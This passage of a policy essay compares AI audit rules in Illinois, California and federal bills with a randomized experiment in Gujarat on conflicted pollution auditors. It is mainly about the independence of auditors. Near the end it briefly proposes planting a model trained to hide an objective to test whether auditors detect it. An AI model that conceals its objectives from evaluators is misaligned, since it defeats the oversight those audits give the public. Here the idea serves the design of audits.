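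Both commitments are voluntary. It is not clear how many evaluators have started work, what they are allowed to see, or whether they can publish their findings without the company's permission. The 31 December deadline from Trump's Super Intelligence Force applies to the external safety auditors promised in the White House accord, so a company could meet it without having any evaluators on site.

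The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator whom a developer chooses and pays has more reason to avoid upsetting that developer. An experiment in India tested how much this matters.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit since 1996. In the system they studied, each factory hired a private auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution and report to the regulator.

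The state certified every audit team and reviewed the certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. So many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

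The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them under new rules, chosen at random, and left the other 240 under the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
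- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured 20% of the auditors' readings again without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in smoke, they reported only 7% of plants as above the limit, but 59% were above it when re-measured. Most of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

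Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell from 29% of readings to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement is unlikely to have come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less, on average, than plants under the old system. The fall was clear for water pollution, but for air pollution it was smaller and could have been due to chance. Most of the overall reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping such values reduces the estimated effect by a third to a half.

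Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they could not say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the reform began paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but this evidence is weaker because the pay began at all the plants under the new rules at once. The reform also did nothing about plants that avoided auditing altogether. In both groups, roughly 30% of plants filed no report in a typical year.

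### How the AI rules compare

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new rules | Illinois from 2028 | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Researchers, at random | The developer | The company, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | The developer | The company may pay |
| State approval of auditors | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent re-checks | Little oversight | 20% of readings | None required | None required |
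| Pay for accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year | No | No |

On most of these points, Illinois resembles the system that failed, and it lacks Gujarat's certification and limit on repeat audits. But Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, whereas factories in Gujarat could tie payment to a favourable report. Unlike Gujarat, it also makes developers publish their audits, so outsiders can look for implausible findings.

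The ban protects an audit firm's fee for the current audit but not its contract for next year. Suppose a firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep it as a client for five years. A harsh report in the first year could cost the firm $8 million in later fees, even though its fee for that report is guaranteed.

The federal proposals that rely on private assessors have the same weakness. The FRONTIER Act would require its assessors to hold a federal licence, but Gujarat licensed its auditors too, and they still wrote false reports. The SAFE AI Act and the American AI Security Act would use government evaluators, which removes the conflict over payment but limits testing to what the government has the staff to do. Companies may also need to rotate embedded evaluators, since psychological research cited by Duflo and colleagues suggests that auditors cannot stay impartial when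 they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

Illinois could copy part of the Gujarat reform without creating a new payment system. The state already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the act. Lawmakers could add the cost of audits to that charge and let the agency assign and pay the auditors.

American financial auditing offers a compromise. Companies choose and pay their auditors, but a non-profit body decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. As Duflo and colleagues describe, Congress created this body in 2002 in response to accounting scandals. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt this.

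### Why the result may not transfer

The re-checks worked because pollution is cheap to measure. A technician could return to the same pipe, use the same method and compare two numbers. A full audit in the experiment cost about $900, while repeating a serious test of whether a model helps people build weapons could take experts several weeks. If the second team got a different answer, nobody would know which team was right, because no established measurement shows how dangerous the model is. An accuracy bonus would then reward auditors for agreeing with whoever checked them.

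A second auditor could check some parts of an AI audit cheaply, much as they could recheck a pollution measurement. These parts include whether the developer ran the tests it listed, whether it ran them before release and on the version it released, and whether the published scores match the records. These checks would catch a company that skipped steps or changed its results, but they would not show whether the tests were any good.

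Regulators could get a little further by testing the auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could have a developer leave a known gap in a set of records, or give auditors a model that researchers have trained to hide an objective, and count how many auditors find the problem. This would measure how well auditors find planted faults, which might differ from naturally occurring ones.

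The market for frontier AI audits is also much smaller. More than 30 audit firms worked in the experiment each year, so the researchers could assign them at random. Frontier AI has only a few large developers and few experienced evaluators. Some evaluators specialise in one kind of risk, so random assignment could send a cybersecurity firm to judge a biology test. Developers would also resist showing their most valuable secrets to a firm they had not chosen, particularly one that works for a competitor.

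Finally, the factories had a reason to clean up and ways to do it. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants that later filed audits had their water or electricity cut off at least once. Factories could also install pollution controls or run them more often. A frontier developer facing a $1 million fine has a much weaker reason to change. If an honest audit showed that its safeguards did not work, the developer might not know how to fix them.
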